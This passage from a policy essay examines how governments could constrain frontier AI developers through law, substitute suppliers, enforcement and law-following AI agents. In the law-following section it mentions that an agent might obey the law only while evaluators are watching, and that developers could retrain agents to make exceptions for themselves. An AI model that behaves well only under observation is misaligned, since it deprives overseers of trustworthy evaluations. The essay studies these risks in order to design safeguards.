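where B is the value of having the order obeyed, D is the daily cost of doing without the model and t is the number of days until a substitute is ready. If a country loses $50 million a day without the model, a 90-day wait costs $4.5 billion and a two-year wait costs $36.5 billion. A government might accept the first to prevent a serious danger but reject the second. The calculation also depends on how long customers take to switch, which may be longer than competitors take to catch up.

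Open-weight models limit t, because no developer can withdraw them, but they may be too weak for the hardest work. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, that British and American government institutes published in July 2026. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the part of Google's browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result, while the most capable closed models did so in 20 cases on average. It completed the whole attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results from them.

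Competition also protects some governments better than others. If Anthropic refused an order from the American government, the government could turn to OpenAI or Google. A smaller country could do the same, but it would still depend on the American government, because all three companies answer to it.

Developers' leads have been short in the past, but they may lengthen. Suppose a developer is four months ahead when its models start to triple the speed of its research. Over the next four months it does what would previously have taken twelve, while its competitor does four months' work, so the gap grows to twelve months' work. If the competitor's research then speeds up in the same way, it is still only four calendar months behind. But each of those months now represents a much larger difference in ability, and the leader may have used the time to win government contracts or buy up chips.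 Public rankings may also understate a lead because they omit models that a developer keeps for itself.

### When officials don't want to enforce

A developer can escape a law without overpowering the state if officials decide not to enforce it. TikTok is a recent example. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that effectively banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it by 19 January 2025. App stores and hosting companies that kept distributing it risked penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January. Three days later, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and later extended the pause several times. Apple and Google had removed the app, but they restored it in February after the attorney general assured them they would not be punished. A deal to transfer control of the American business did not close until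 January 2026.

The law made no difference once the president chose not to enforce it, even though it was valid, its penalties were enormous and the companies had complied at first. Courts could do little, because since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) they have generally presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

Officials may hold back from enforcing the law against a company because they share its interests. In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. A government that earns money from each sale has a reason to approve sales that its security experts might question. Officials may also be lenient with a developer whose models they use every day, or whose success they see as a victory over China.

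AI companies also spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that oppose strict state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

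Lobbying doesn't prove capture, because companies know things that legislators need to hear, and here they paid for opposing campaigns. But both sides' money came largely from the industry, and a legislator who saw what happened to Bores might avoid the subject. The East India Company also used its money to influence politics. In 1695, seventy years before the company's rule in India began, Parliament found that it had secretly spent large sums this way and sent its former governor, Sir Thomas Cooke, to the Tower of London.

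### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

If AI agents replace people who might have refused an unlawful order, one response is to make the agents refuse too. O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents law-following AIs. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on the agents, without giving them the rights of a person, and require developers to design them to comply. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) judges an agent with government power by whether it obeys the law even when someone instructs it not to.

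O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's sight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but an AI agent in the same job could not pay damages or be deterred by a lawsuit, and the state itself may be immune. Because punishment after the event would do little, they want the agent tested before the government deploys it. They are less sure about imposing the same requirement on private companies, because it could restrict innovation and personal liberty.

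They also suggest ways to enforce the rule without suing anybody. Courts could cancel a contract or regulation that a lawless agent had produced. Government agents could refuse to deal with agents that lack a certificate, and chips could block them from running.

Deciding which laws an agent must follow, and whose interpretation of them, is much harder. An agent that relied on its own judgement might reach a strange conclusion and act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, but some limits on the executive never reach a court. Agents could also have responded differently to Commerce's June letter to Anthropic. One that predicted a court would reject the letter might have kept serving foreign customers, while a more cautious one would have cut them off. An agent can also misjudge the facts. A pharmacy agent that could not recognise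 the warden's note as a forgery might withhold the medicine in good faith.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law can impose duties on something that isn't a person, and points to entities in Spanish law that already have this status. The paper's doubts are technical, since an agent may follow the law only while evaluators are watching. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records ideas from more than forty scholars who met in August 2025, but is not intended as a statement of consensus.

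A more basic problem is that a developer that wanted to break the law could retrain its agents to disregard it or to make an exception for the developer. To detect this, outsiders would have to test the agents the developer actually uses, and test them again after each update. American developers also now have a reason not to build agents that refuse unlawful orders. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling may let the Pentagon exclude developers for such refusals, and an official who wants an unlawful order carried out is unlikely to describe it as unlawful.

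AI agents that follow the law would still be worth having in government, where they could replace some of the protection that human employees now provide. They would help against a dishonest developer only if someone other than the developer could verify that they follow the law.

### Conditions for effective control

These theories and cases suggest six conditions under which a statute could constrain a developer with decisive technical control. Two cases are too few to prove that all six are necessary, and strength in one condition may make up for weakness in another.

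Somebody outside the company must be able to detect a violation. The threat of punishment doesn't deter a developer that expects to keep its violation secret, and suppliers can't respond together to a violation they don't know about. Outside detection will matter more as companies employ fewer people who might report violations.

The state also needs experts who do not depend on the developer. Ministers could read the East India Company's letters after 1773, but the letters were useful only to someone who understood Indian affairs. If a developer warns that a shutdown would wreck the power grid, a government without its own experts can't tell whether that is true. Some of these experts will leave for better-paid jobs at the developers, so the state will probably have to pay them far more than it usually pays civil servants.

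A state can more easily withstand a developer's refusal if it has an alternative supplier, which is the condition Ukraine most obviously lacked. Governments can keep two developers' models in use, test regularly that one can replace the other, and run some copies on their own computers. This costs more than relying on the best model alone, and in a war a small difference in quality between the models might matter a great deal.

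Sanctions must be credible, meaning that officials can impose them without hurting the country more than the company. A threat to imprison an executive who defies a court is more credible than a threat to destroy an essential developer, because the company can replace the executive and keep its services running. Parliament's power to refuse a new charter worked partly because Parliament could take away one privilege at a time.

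Courts and officials must be willing to act. The TikTok case shows that a strong statute can't make up for a president who won't enforce it. Legislators can reduce this risk by letting several parties enforce the same law, such as a federal agency, state attorneys general and people harmed by a breach, but some of them may sue for political reasons or make conflicting demands. Limiting officials' financial interests in AI companies would also help, though it wouldn't change the mind of an official who sincerely thinks enforcement would let China win.

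Finally, governments should make the rules before they come to depend on a developer. Once an army or a pension system relies on a developer, the developer can demand concessions in return for accepting new duties. The Pentagon got its Starlink contract more than a year after Ukraine's army came to rely on the service. Legislators who act early may regulate the wrong danger. That is a good reason to wait before setting detailed technical standards, but a weaker reason to delay rules on notice before withdrawal, access for inspectors and the state's right to keep running the copies it has paid for.

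A government that has missed this chance may get another, as Parliament did when the East India Company needed a loan. Woodward and Rogoyski think most frontier developers carry more debt relative to their income than would be acceptable in almost any other industry. If one asks for a public loan or guarantee, the government can set conditions that it could not have imposed a year earlier.
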